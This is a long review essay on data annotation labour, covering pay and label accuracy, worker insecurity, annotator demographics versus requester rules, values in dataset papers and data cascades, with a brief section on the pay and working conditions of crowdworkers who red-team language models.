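In December 2024 and January 2025, workers in California sued Scale AI, the company behind the Remotasks platform, alleging that it had underpaid them and misclassified them as independent contractors. The dispute is much the same as the one in the 1985 case about people who looked up telephone numbers at home.

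Fairwork gave six of the 16 platforms it rated a point for recognising freedom of association or providing a way to resolve disputes, up from two in its previous ratings, but found none that bargained with a workers' body. It also counted 56 changes that platforms had made since July 2023, which matter to workers whether or not they improve the labels. Remotasks, for instance, began to pay workers for the time they spend loading and reviewing a task before they start labelling.

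### Does higher pay improve accuracy?

Research on whether higher pay improves data quality has produced conflicting results. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) cites research in which higher pay significantly improved quality, research in which quality rose with pay up to a point and then fell, and research in which it stayed the same. In a well-known 2009 study, better-paid workers on Mechanical Turk completed more tasks but did not do them better. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate gave them no extra motivation.

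In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues asked 1,000 US workers on Mechanical Turk to proofread an article into which the researchers had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. All the workers had accepted the task for $0.50. The researchers then told some workers that they would receive another $1 whatever they did, told others that they would receive it if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found, and told the rest nothing about a bonus.

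Under the usual terms, where a requester can refuse to pay, an extra dollar led workers to find an average of 1.3 more of the 20 mistakes, whether or not the dollar was conditional. This was a small improvement, given that the extra dollar tripled the payment.

The second part of the experiment bears more directly on insecurity. Ho and colleagues guaranteed half the workers their basic payment if they found at least one mistake. This guarantee reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 in the group where everyone received the extra dollar. The researchers suggest that workers normally put in effort partly because they fear their work will be rejected.

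Removing the fear of rejection made the work worse, by about as much as the extra dollar made it better, so fair treatment and accurate data don't always go together. But the result supports one part of the mechanism, because it suggests that the threat of rejection changes what workers do. With spelling mistakes, the requester and the worker agree on what counts as a right answer, so the threat produces more correct answers. In a task like Gonzalo's, the same threat would produce more answers that match the requester's definition.

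Ho and colleagues also explain why earlier results conflicted. Pay can help only when more effort produces better work. Reading an article twice will turn up more mistakes, but a second look at an obvious picture of a dog won't change the label. The researchers tried four kinds of task and found that bonuses helped in those where workers who spent longer did better. The size of the bonus matters too. One earlier study had offered an extra $0.03 on top of $0.30, which may have been too little to motivate workers.

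*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort. This finding is limited because, according to Ho and colleagues, even the smallest bonus was four times the base payment, and there was no group without a bonus. Workers did try harder when the bonus rose between two similar tasks, and less hard when it fell, which suggests that they judge pay against what they have just been earning.

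### Clear rules and the choice of right answer

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* tested pay and instructions together. The researchers recruited 307 people through the platform Prolific and asked each of them to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. One group received detailed rules about steps, kerbs and ramps, another received a less complete version, and a third was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help. Some participants in each group could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

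People with the full rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for those with the incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with the general standard. The bonus mattered much less, with average accuracy at 80.1% with it and 78.2% without. When each group was considered separately, the bonus made a significant difference only for people with the full rules. People who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer on each picture.

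On these figures, a requester with a fixed budget would do better to improve the instructions than to offer a bonus. But one of the researchers had decided the correct answers in advance by applying the full rules, which required a ramp to have a handrail. A participant given the general standard might reasonably conclude that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp alone without a handrail, and be marked wrong. So some of the 10.7-point advantage may come from having seen the rules used to set the answers, rather than from judging accessibility better.

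The experiment measures how well people follow the requester's definition, which is useful because requesters often want workers to apply a particular rule. But a panel of wheelchair users might have written a different answer key, and the results can't show which group in the experiment would have come closest to it.

The pay in this study may also have been much higher than what workers in Venezuela earn. The paper describes £4.50 in one place as an hourly rate and in another as the payment for the whole task, which took less than five minutes on average. If the second description is right, the basic rate was more than £50 an hour. A small effect from adding a bonus to that rate would be weak evidence of what happens when someone earns too little to live on.

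In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), Mechanical Turk workers told researchers that higher pay and bonuses made them try harder. The lowest rate they would accept averaged $13.72 an hour. But one respondent warned that extremely high pay makes people rush to finish as many items as possible before others take the rest. That rushing comes from competition for scarce tasks, which Alejandra also described, and a requester could reduce it by reserving a set number of items for each worker.

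Conditions besides pay may also affect accuracy. The Buenos Aires workers told Miceli and Posada that they would perform better if they knew more about the requesters and their products. An experiment in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) gives this limited support. Workers marked the centres of cells in images, and some believed that nobody would use their labels. On the stricter of two measures, that group's quality was 7.2% lower than that of people who knew nothing about the purpose. Telling people that the work was meaningful seemed to make less difference, with a marginal effect in the United States and none in India.

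### Would secure workers speak up?

None of these experiments tested whether insecure workers stay silent about faulty categories. The fieldwork comes closer to testing this, because it allows a rough comparison between salaried employees in Buenos Aires and platform workers in Venezuela. The employees had a steady income and could ask a team leader for help, and their written instructions contained no threats of bans. If piece rates and bans were the main cause of silence, the employees should have challenged requesters much more often.

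Miceli and Posada found little sign of this. Most of the employees they asked said that if they were unsure about an instruction, they would go with the requester's view, because the requester knew what the product was for. Any concerns the employees raised had to pass through several managers and hardly ever reached the requester. A steady salary was evidently not enough to change this, but the employees still had few other jobs to go to, so the comparison doesn't rule out dependence as a cause. However, the chain of command may have blocked objections whatever the workers earned.

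Requesters prefer annotation companies to cheaper platforms, which Miceli and Posada take as evidence that cheap labour goes with poor quality. They suggest that better conditions might cost less than correcting a dataset later. They may be right, but the requesters gave other reasons for their preference. They valued being able to talk to a manager and having much the same team throughout a project. The price a requester pays also covers managers and reviewers, so it is a poor guide to labellers' wages.

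A better test would include a deliberate fault in the instructions, such as a missing category that a careful worker would notice. Researchers could vary the pay, guarantee some workers payment regardless of their answers, and give half of each group an easy way to report problems. Comparing how many workers in each group reported the fault would show whether the amount of pay, the guarantee or the easy way to report problems made a difference.

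### Who takes the work

Pay can also change a dataset by determining who works on it, even when workers are careful and unafraid. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) cites earlier research showing that Venezuelans made up nearly 75% of the workforce on some data work platforms. Dollars were worth more in Venezuela, so this could happen without requesters seeking out Venezuelan opinions. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), however, describes a platform that limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in international projects. Who does the labeling probably matters little for lane markings but could matter a great deal for insults.

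The effect is most direct when workers supply the data themselves. Miceli and Posada found platform tasks that asked for photographs of workers or their relatives, including children. These tasks paid a few dollars, compared with a few cents for looking up information online, and workers' need for money outweighed their worries about privacy. In Buenos Aires, employees photographed their own and their relatives' identity documents and made altered copies so that an e-commerce company could train a model to spot fakes. Some were uneasy, and managers had to reassure them without saying much about the project because of a confidentiality agreement. People with more money or better job options would find it easier to refuse, so their faces and documents are probably scarcer in such datasets.

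Hiring where labour is cheap can also cause mistakes. Two of the three Venezuelan platforms gave instructions only in English, and the third used automatic translations that contained errors. Most of the workers knew little English. Yolima, one of the workers, said that most of her errors involved parts of the bathroom, because the platform used a different label for what she called a shower. Here a working condition clearly affected the labels, but the remedy would be a good Spanish translation, since a higher wage alone would not have helped her.

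### Paying people to attack a model

Red teamers have to think up harmful requests and read what the model produces. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic described a large early project of this kind in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They hired 324 people in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance platform Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The researchers estimated that people could finish at least two sets an hour, which put the pay at or above California's minimum wage. The Upwork workers received $20 an hour.

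About 50 of these people wrote roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. A fixed payment per set rewards someone who finds an approach that works and repeats it with small changes, while an hourly rate leaves more room to try something that might fail. It is reasonable to suspect that the form of payment affected the variety of attacks, but the researchers did not test this. Still, the dataset depends heavily on the habits of a few dozen people who found the work worthwhile.

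Ganguli and colleagues warned participants about the material and told them to choose topics they could tolerate. In a survey, participants on average said they enjoyed the task and did not report strong negative feelings. These results are reassuring about this project, but people who found the task upsetting could stop, and months of such work may affect people differently. Letting participants choose also affects the data, because if most of them avoid the most disturbing subjects, the dataset will contain fewer attacks involving those subjects. That is a good reason to plan for specialist testers rather than take the choice away.

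Two papers from 2024 discuss how red teaming affects the people who do it. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, a research workshop proposal by Alice Qian Zhang and colleagues, raises questions about how companies select red teamers, what blind spots they bring, and how harmful content affects them psychologically. In *AI Red-Teaming Is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues argue that researchers should study red teamers' values, employment and mental health early enough to avoid repeating the mistakes made with content moderators, who review harmful posts for social media companies. Neither paper measures how common distress is among red teamers or whether it makes their judgements less reliable.

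The comparison with moderators is persuasive when it comes to exposure, but red teamers also have to imagine the harm and write it down. In another lawsuit against Scale AI, filed in January 2025, contractors alleged that the company had made them write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support. Even if a court accepted all these allegations, they would show that the workers were harmed, not that the prompts were faulty.

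Automation has taken over part of the work of writing test prompts. Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that one language model could generate them for another, so people need not write each one. Somebody still has to decide which harms to look for and check whether the results make sense, so some of the labour moves from writing to reviewing. Developers have also kept human attackers. In 2025, Anthropic was still describing outside workers who probe its models for weaknesses. People are harder to replace where a harm depends on local language. Tattle had people write its Hindi safety prompts because it did not want to rely on machine translation.

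## Do labels go wrong because of workers' bias or because of power?

In 2015, Facebook's software classified the names of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America as false, and Facebook cancelled their accounts. The software flagged names with several words or unusual capital letters. Miceli and colleagues open *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* with this case because it has two possible explanations.

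One explanation is biased data. If the software learned mostly from Anglo-Western names, adding names from other cultures would help. Miceli and colleagues say that this approach "is not wrong", but they think it leaves out the questions of what a real name is, who decides, and whether Facebook needs such a rule at all. Better data would probably have saved these users' accounts, but it would not have helped people whose friends know them by a name that the rule excludes, because the software would be applying the rule correctly.

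The case illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it, because Miceli and colleagues don't establish what data Facebook used or whether anyone labelled it. A programmer's crude rule about capital letters could have caused the same problem.

### Three premises about workers

The commentary mainly criticises research on "worker bias", which treats data workers' opinions as a source of error. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju compared workers' opinions on particular topics with the labels they gave when asked to spot bias. They write that workers' bias results in "weaker and noisy ground-truth data". Miceli and colleagues criticise a related 2019 paper by Hube and others and identify three premises in this kind of work.

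One premise of the bias explanation is that data should match a single truth, and that bias is a departure from it. Miceli and colleagues reply that data always reflects somebody's view of the world, so nobody can identify bias from a neutral position. This is persuasive for labeling a sarcastic remark about an accent, but less so for labeling a dented car door. And if all data is biased, calling one dataset biased doesn't tell us whether it is worse than another.

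Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera had already objected in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the word "bias" implies that bias-free data is possible. They suggest basing regulation on legal definitions of discrimination instead. Their example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants it rated as high risk, 63% of African Americans and 59% of white people reoffended, which looks fair. But among those who did not reoffend, it had rated 47% of African Americans and fewer than a quarter of white people as high risk. Mathematicians have proved that a system can almost never satisfy all the common definitions of fairness. Somebody therefore has to choose which bias to remove, and Miceli and colleagues want researchers to examine who makes that choice.

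Explaining wrong labels by workers' bias also assumes that workers are free enough to label according to their own judgement. Miceli and colleagues answer that managers and clients have usually decided the correct answer beforehand, as researchers also found in the 2020 fieldwork, and that workers who depart from it risk a ban. This dispute, unlike the one about truth, is about facts that researchers can check.

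The remaining premise is that workers' judgement makes data worse. Miceli and colleagues suggest that dissent could alert people to wider problems with a dataset. This seems to conflict with their claim about freedom, because workers with no room for judgement could not express dissent in their labels. They seem to mean that workers have useful views but requesters discourage them from expressing them, which would make the argument consistent. Still, judgement sometimes makes data worse. A worker who agrees with a slanted sentence may not notice the slant, and it is reasonable to call that a mistake.

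Miceli and colleagues did not review the literature systematically, so they can't say how much research on worker bias relies on all three premises. Some researchers had already abandoned the idea of a single truth. Miceli and colleagues cite a 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty that defends disagreement as useful information, and Aroyo later helped build one of the best-known datasets about differences between annotators.

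### How much do annotators' backgrounds matter?

That dataset is DICES, described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and kept the ratings of 104 after removing people whose work looked careless. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item. All the raters answered the same 16 questions, so differences between their ratings can't come from different instructions. The researchers avoid calling these differences bias because they think some of them are worth preserving.

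Some conversations divided raters sharply. In one, described in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), the chatbot replied cheerfully to a mention of lynching. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. But across the project's full set of 1,340 conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect on ratings by itself.

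Combinations of traits mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to give an answer other than "safe", and East Asian women were less likely than White men to answer "unsafe". The second estimate rests on few people, since the relevant category had only 24 raters, including men. Age also had a clear effect, but the paper's text and one of its captions give opposite directions for it. The largest differences were between rounds of data collection. The rounds that differed most also used different conversations and mostly different people, so this isn't clear evidence that the way a project is set up matters more than who takes part.

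A larger study of images found real but modest differences between groups of raters. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, gave 1,000 generated images, each with its prompt, to 637 raters spread evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Black raters tended to give higher harm scores than White raters (a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference), as did women compared with men (0.55).

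Differences of that size can still change whether an image is flagged. The researchers simulated panels of five raters, which is realistic for a commercial project. In the "bias" category, which had 450 images, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images (about 6%) that panels of everyone else passed. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary collection, because the researchers favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

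In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) are more sceptical about broad categories. They reanalysed four English datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive comments, using a method that allows for some people being stricter than others. In two of the datasets, no personal trait affected ratings by itself; its effect depended on the comment or on another trait. In one dataset, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In another, older people gave lower ratings than younger people among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals, so the two patterns would partly cancel out in an average by age.

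Some of these patterns may not replicate. When Maurer and colleagues divided the annotators of a third dataset into two similar halves, only about half the effects appeared in both. In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors were whether the annotator minded seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed. Those answers are very close to judging the comment toxic, so they are weak evidence about anyone's background.

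Other recent work gives a similar picture:

- *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, concludes that group traits matter particularly in socially charged tasks and do not consistently explain differences elsewhere.
- *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports mostly small associations in labels for posts about American elections. The strongest, between political ideology and the label "speculation", was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.
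- *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that people's moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than broad demographic groups do. These are harder to collect, so demographic groups remain a useful substitute.
- *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in labels for sexism to the tweets themselves, which leaves 8% for demographics and unexplained error together.

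Annotators' backgrounds can still matter despite that last figure. If a collection has many obviously harmless tweets, the percentage attributed to the tweets will be high however annotators label the difficult ones. In the same study, annotators from Africa were much less likely than others to call a tweet sexist.

A person's background also includes their economic position. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), a model that grouped annotators by how they labelled hate speech partly separated them by income. This is only a correlation, but because pay influences who does the labelling, it means bias and inequality partly overlap as explanations.

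### When is a disagreement about values?

Raters who receive the same instructions may still be doing different tasks. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) returned to the 350 DICES conversations and derived a short set of readable rules for each rater that predicted which conversations that person would mark as unsafe. They then compared these rules with ones derived from safety experts' labels.

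Some raters misunderstood the task. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but they marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user had said. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The instructions didn't specify whether changing the subject was good enough, so Oesterling and colleagues classify this as unclear wording.

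They also found differences between groups of raters, which they attribute to values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

This disagreement is again about changing the subject. The researchers attribute it to unclear wording in one place and to a difference in values in another, and they acknowledge that the boundary between the two is blurred. A requester could clarify the wording by declaring that changing the subject is safe, but that would also settle the disagreement in favour of the older raters. The annotators don't get to make that decision.

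Aroyo and colleagues also report that the expert label differed from the majority of raters in 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Raters who judged the user's words by mistake would have been too strict, so that mistake can't explain why the majority was usually more lenient when the two disagreed. The experts were company staff, who write the guidelines for raters. For about a third of these conversations, the label depends on whether a dataset user trusts the staff or the raters. The proportion would differ in a less contentious collection, since the researchers chose conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot.

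### Ten people and one comment

To test whether labels go wrong because of workers' bias or because of power, researchers can change either the annotators or the instructions while keeping the other the same.

Suppose ten people read the sarcastic remark about an accent, and the requester asks whether they personally find it offensive. Five say yes and five say no. Ten people make 45 possible pairs. Each group of five contains 10 pairs that agree, so 20 of the 45 pairs agree, or 44%.

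The requester now adds a rule that a comment is offensive only if it contains a slur or a threat. The remark contains neither, so nine people label it "not offensive". The tenth overlooks the rule or refuses to follow it, and labels the remark "offensive". The nine form 36 agreeing pairs out of 45, so agreement is 80%.

Agreement has risen sharply, though perhaps nobody has changed their opinion of the remark. If the requester had instead ruled that mocking an accent is always offensive, the same ten people might have split nine to one the other way, which would give the same 80% agreement but the opposite label.

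Suppose the requester asks the open question again, this time to ten people who have the accent, and eight of them find the remark offensive. The instructions are the same as in the first case, so the difference comes from the people. If these ten were then given the rule about slurs and threats, they might also split nine to one for "not offensive", and the labels would not show the effect of their background.

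### What happens when the instructions change

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third made the same judgment with only a short definition.

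| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open question | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rules | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance, and equals 1 when everyone agrees. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the instructions are by far the most likely reason for the difference.

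Detailed rules left annotators little room for personal judgement, which supports Miceli and colleagues' view of how much freedom annotators have. But a short definition made no useful difference. Annotators who received one disagreed about much the same posts as those given the open question, so they apparently relied on their own views. Many commercial tasks may offer similarly brief guidance. The annotators in Sofia who sorted faces into seven ethnicities, for example, had only a short email.

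The experiment measured the effect of instructions, which may not be an effect of power. People follow the rules of a board game without fearing whoever wrote them. A social media company also has a legitimate reason to want labels that match its published policy. Röttger and colleagues argue that detailed guidelines make a requester more accountable, because outsiders can read and object to them. The researchers also warn that whoever writes the guidelines may disregard minority views.

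Rules don't completely remove the influence of an annotator's background. Röttger and colleagues cite 2019 research in which carefully worded prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not eliminate it. In the image study by Rastogi and colleagues, raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57 when they rated harm for themselves and 0.53 when they rated it for others. The same people rated the same images, so the wording of the question affected how much background mattered.

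Instructions have a similar influence when workers write the data themselves. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 language benchmarks and the examples requesters had shown to workers. On average, about 73% of a benchmark's examples shared one pattern of wording, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the items workers then wrote. In a set of questions about event duration, every example used "how long", as did 88% of the workers' questions. The patterns were much rarer when the researchers collected data for two of the benchmarks without showing workers any examples.

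The requesters did much to limit the variety of the questions, though probably without meaning to. Someone who saw only the finished questions might conclude that the workers were unimaginative. "Power" seems too strong a word for the requesters' influence, since nobody was using the phrase "how long" to protect their own interests. A requester who wants more variety can simply provide more varied examples.

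Most of these experiments change one thing at a time, but *Activating the Annotator* (2026) varies both the annotators' background and the labeling procedure. Its 104 annotators included people with and without direct experience of the subject, such as immigration or religion, and some in each group also went through a stage meant to elicit their experience. This design can show whether background matters more under one procedure than another. However, the study doesn't vary a requester's rule about the right answer.

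### Does "power" predict anything?

If workers' bias explains wrong labels, labels should change when different people answer the same question. They do, modestly on average and sometimes dramatically for a particular comment. This explanation applies to open questions, short definitions and the gaps in longer rules. It also applies to plain mistakes, though these need better training rather than a more diverse group of annotators.

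Power, as Miceli and colleagues use the term, is harder to test than bias. They propose studying who data workers are, what requesters want, and how documentation could record the relationship between them. These are good questions, but they don't yield predictions about what will happen to a label. Miceli and colleagues also say that the questions can't be answered with numbers alone, and they recommend fieldwork.

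Their claim that workers have little freedom does imply that labels should depend more on the requester's rule than on who applies it. Röttger and colleagues' results fit this prediction when the requester gives a detailed rule and contradict it when the requester gives only a definition. Even the result with the detailed rule doesn't show that power was the cause, because a rule written by a committee of volunteers might have raised agreement just as much. It would be stronger evidence if people followed the same rule more closely when the requester could ban them, but none of these experiments varied that threat.

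The idea mainly shifts attention from workers' bias to power. That shift is useful because a study that gives every annotator the same instructions can't detect an effect those instructions had on all of them. Comparing more annotators also won't explain why Facebook has a rule about real names, or why a dataset user trusts the expert's label over the crowd's.

Finished datasets rarely help to show how much of the mislabeling comes from workers' bias and how much from power. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators don't normally record which guideline they relied on. It mentions one exception, a 2023 project on antisemitism in which annotators had to name the guideline that applied to each item.

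## Which values do datasets carry, and why does data work earn little credit?

Annotators leave few records of their reasoning, but the people who build a dataset usually publish a paper explaining why it was worth making, and readers can infer from this what they valued. Critics had concentrated on the contents of datasets, such as a bias towards white, male and Western people. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) therefore called for research into how and why people had made the datasets, and whose values had influenced the choice of data.

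A value here means a property that people consider desirable in a particular kind of thing, such as accuracy in a machine learning model. The word covers technical merits as well as moral ones, so low cost and fairness can both be values.

### How to find a value in a dataset

Suppose the team that collects video comments can afford a million labels. It could label a million comments once each, or 100,000 comments ten times each. The team chooses the million comments and describes the result in its paper as the largest dataset of its kind. It explains how it removed duplicates but doesn't mention what the labellers earned or where they lived.

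The team boasts about the dataset's size but doesn't mention the labellers, which suggests that it expected readers to admire size and not to ask about the labellers. Its spending shows that it gave up any record of disagreement.

All of this evidence can mislead. The team may have boasted about size only because reviewers like it, and may have paid the labellers well but cut the paragraph about it to save space. Spending is harder to fake, but it reveals a preference only if the team had a real alternative. If the planned model doesn't work at all with fewer than a million comments, the choice is weak evidence of what the team cared about.

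### Four preferences in computer vision

Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, studied what the makers of computer vision datasets wrote about them and what they left out. They sampled 113 datasets, described in 114 publications, from a list of about 500 they had assembled. They coded the publications on 95 variables, including some on pay and ethics review, and also read them more loosely for recurring themes.

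They concluded that dataset makers preferred efficiency to care. The makers praised quick and cheap ways of gathering and labelling images, and wrote much less about the people in the pictures or the people doing the labelling. The makers also preferred universality to context, wanting datasets to represent the visual world in general rather than a particular place or use. In the Sofia faces project, for example, annotators had to fit every face into one short list of ethnicities.

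The dataset makers also valued impartiality over stating their own position. They presented their data as unbiased and seldom discussed how their backgrounds might have influenced it. Finally, they valued model work over data work, treating datasets mainly as a way to get better models and giving less attention to how people make and maintain them.

These are interpretations, and the researchers did not report how often two coders agreed. They also found counterexamples and acknowledge that vision researchers might describe their own values differently. The phrase "efficiency over care" suggests a trade-off, which a publication alone can't establish. A team that writes two pages about its fast labelling tool and nothing about pay may have treated its labellers well. Still, when so many teams leave out the same things, it is reasonable to conclude that the field doesn't expect authors to discuss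 them.

### What influential papers praise

The pattern extends beyond computer vision. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every value that a sentence presented as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

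The most common values were performance (in 96% of papers), generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). The researchers looked specifically for autonomy, justice and respect for persons, and found none in any paper. Sixty-eight papers didn't mention any need in society, and only four explained rigorously how the project would help meet one. Ninety-eight didn't mention possible harm, although some of the papers dealt with face-swapping or identifying people in images.

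Papers at a technical conference can be expected to praise technical merits, and someone who proves a theorem without mentioning justice is not necessarily opposed to justice. The argument is more interesting when it turns to how researchers measure these merits. The papers averaged performance over all examples, counting each equally, and did not discuss that choice.

Suppose a test set has 900 comments in one dialect and 100 in another, and a model labels 95% of the first group correctly and 50% of the second. Its average accuracy is 90.5% across all the comments and 72.5% if each dialect counts equally. Both calculations are correct, but a researcher who reports only the first has decided that the smaller group should matter less.

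Efficiency is less clear-cut. Only 15% of the papers that praised it valued methods that need few resources. More often, authors meant that a method could handle larger models or datasets. Birhane and colleagues argue that this favours organisations that already have a lot of computing power. That may be the overall effect, but a method that halves the cost of training also helps a poor laboratory, whatever its inventors intended.

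The team's labels were also a product of data work, and they were not very consistent. Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time about which values a sentence contained, but the chance-corrected agreement score for values per paper was only 0.45. The gap is probably because two people can easily agree that most of the 75 possible values are absent. The annotators agreed much more on which values were most common, so the overall ranking is more trustworthy than any single label.

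The sample also ends just before 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. A newer sample would surely contain more references to harm, but authors who discuss harm because a conference requires it may not care about it any more than before. Birhane and colleagues point out that researchers write conference papers to win over reviewers, so the results are good evidence of what the field rewards but weaker evidence of what individual researchers want.

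Company money might help explain what the field rewards. Between 2008–2009 and 2018–2019, the share of these papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55%, and the share with an author from a big technology firm rose from 13% to 47%. These figures don't show that companies changed anyone's values, and Birhane and colleagues left comparisons between years to later research. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended the search for values to other parts of computer science, but also leaves the connection with funding to future work.

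### Did these values shape the data?

Stated values alone do not determine what goes into a dataset. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *Building Better Datasets*, describe a team that cared about diversity but partly failed to produce diverse data. They interviewed 18 dataset creators between July and September 2022, including Gould, who worked on a collection of recordings of people assembling IKEA furniture.

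The team wanted variety so that a model would learn to recognise what people were doing and not just where they were. It recorded people in five environments and had them assemble different furniture in the same environment. The team also wanted more women, but most of the people it recruited were students from its own computer science department, and only a quarter of the recruits were women. It lacked the resources to keep recruiting, so it accepted the imbalance.

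The team aimed for a balanced dataset, and this aim influenced its choice of rooms and furniture. But money and the make-up of one department had more influence on its choice of people, and the recordings were less balanced than the team intended. This supports the claim that resources shape data. It also suggests that values can't be read directly from a finished dataset, since somebody who saw only the recordings might wrongly think the team didn't care about balance.

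The case is less convincing as evidence of the imbalance's effects. Orr and Crawford present the imbalance as the reason an off-the-shelf program for estimating body positions worked worse on the women in the recordings than on the men. But the program had already been trained on other data, so the shortage of women in this dataset can't have caused its errors. The team suspected differences in clothing, including headscarves, that were missing from the datasets used to train such programs. If so, the errors came from choices made earlier by the people who built those datasets.

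Teams may also face pressure from their employers. Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Data Equity*, surveyed 47 people in the United States who worked on data for language technology, mostly in late 2023, and held a focus group with five in March 2024. They use "data equity" to mean datasets that are representative, accurate in context and made with the people concerned. They found persistent tensions between this aim and commercial objectives. Because they studied practitioners' views and did not audit any systems, their results can't show how often commercial objectives took priority or how that changed the data.

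A rival explanation is that dataset makers were responding to technical needs. *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments* examines six widely cited vision benchmarks published between 2004 and 2020, including ImageNet and MS COCO. It finds that the choice of categories depended heavily on expected practical uses and on which images people could download. Data collection also favoured categories that words can describe unambiguously. A team could therefore collect thousands of pictures of zebras and none of grief without having any opinion about which matters more.

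A lack of money explains much of what looks like a preference for universality. It is harder to separate from a preference for efficiency, because using whatever is easy to download is efficient. The two lead to different choices when costs fall. If recruiting women becomes cheap, a team that only lacked money will recruit them, while a team that didn't care will spend the savings on more recordings of students.

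Technical need also depends on what a team is trying to build. It needs pictures of everything only if it has already decided to make a model that recognises everything. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, looked at such a decision in medical imaging, where researchers can use a foundation model, which is large and general-purpose, or a more specialised one. They found detailed justifications both for using foundation models and for avoiding them, so the technology doesn't determine the choice, at least in that field. Their evidence again comes from what researchers write, though, and laboratory budgets or early drafts would better show why a team chose as it did.

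### Data cascades

Of the four preferences, the one for model work over data work has the most support from outside published papers. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for areas where mistakes can hurt someone, such as cancer diagnosis, loans and road safety. The interviews lasted about 75 minutes each and ran from May to July 2020. Twenty-three participants worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States, ten in Nigeria and four in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. More than half worked at startups.

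The researchers were looking for "data cascades", in which an early fault in the data causes a series of problems that often become visible only after a system is in use. In one example, developers trained models on very clean images to detect eye disease, and the models failed in clinics when the images had small specks of dust on them.

Of the 53 participants, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The researchers sorted the cascades by cause:

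| Cause | All | India | East and West Africa | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing physical conditions | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little expertise in the subject | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

The 92% figure is unsurprising, because the participants had typically worked in AI for more than four years and the definition of a cascade covers anything from wasted time to a patient losing their sight. The percentage counts people rather than projects, so it doesn't mean that 92% of AI systems have a cascade. The regional differences are only suggestive, because the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and relied on what people told them.

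### A cascade from start to finish

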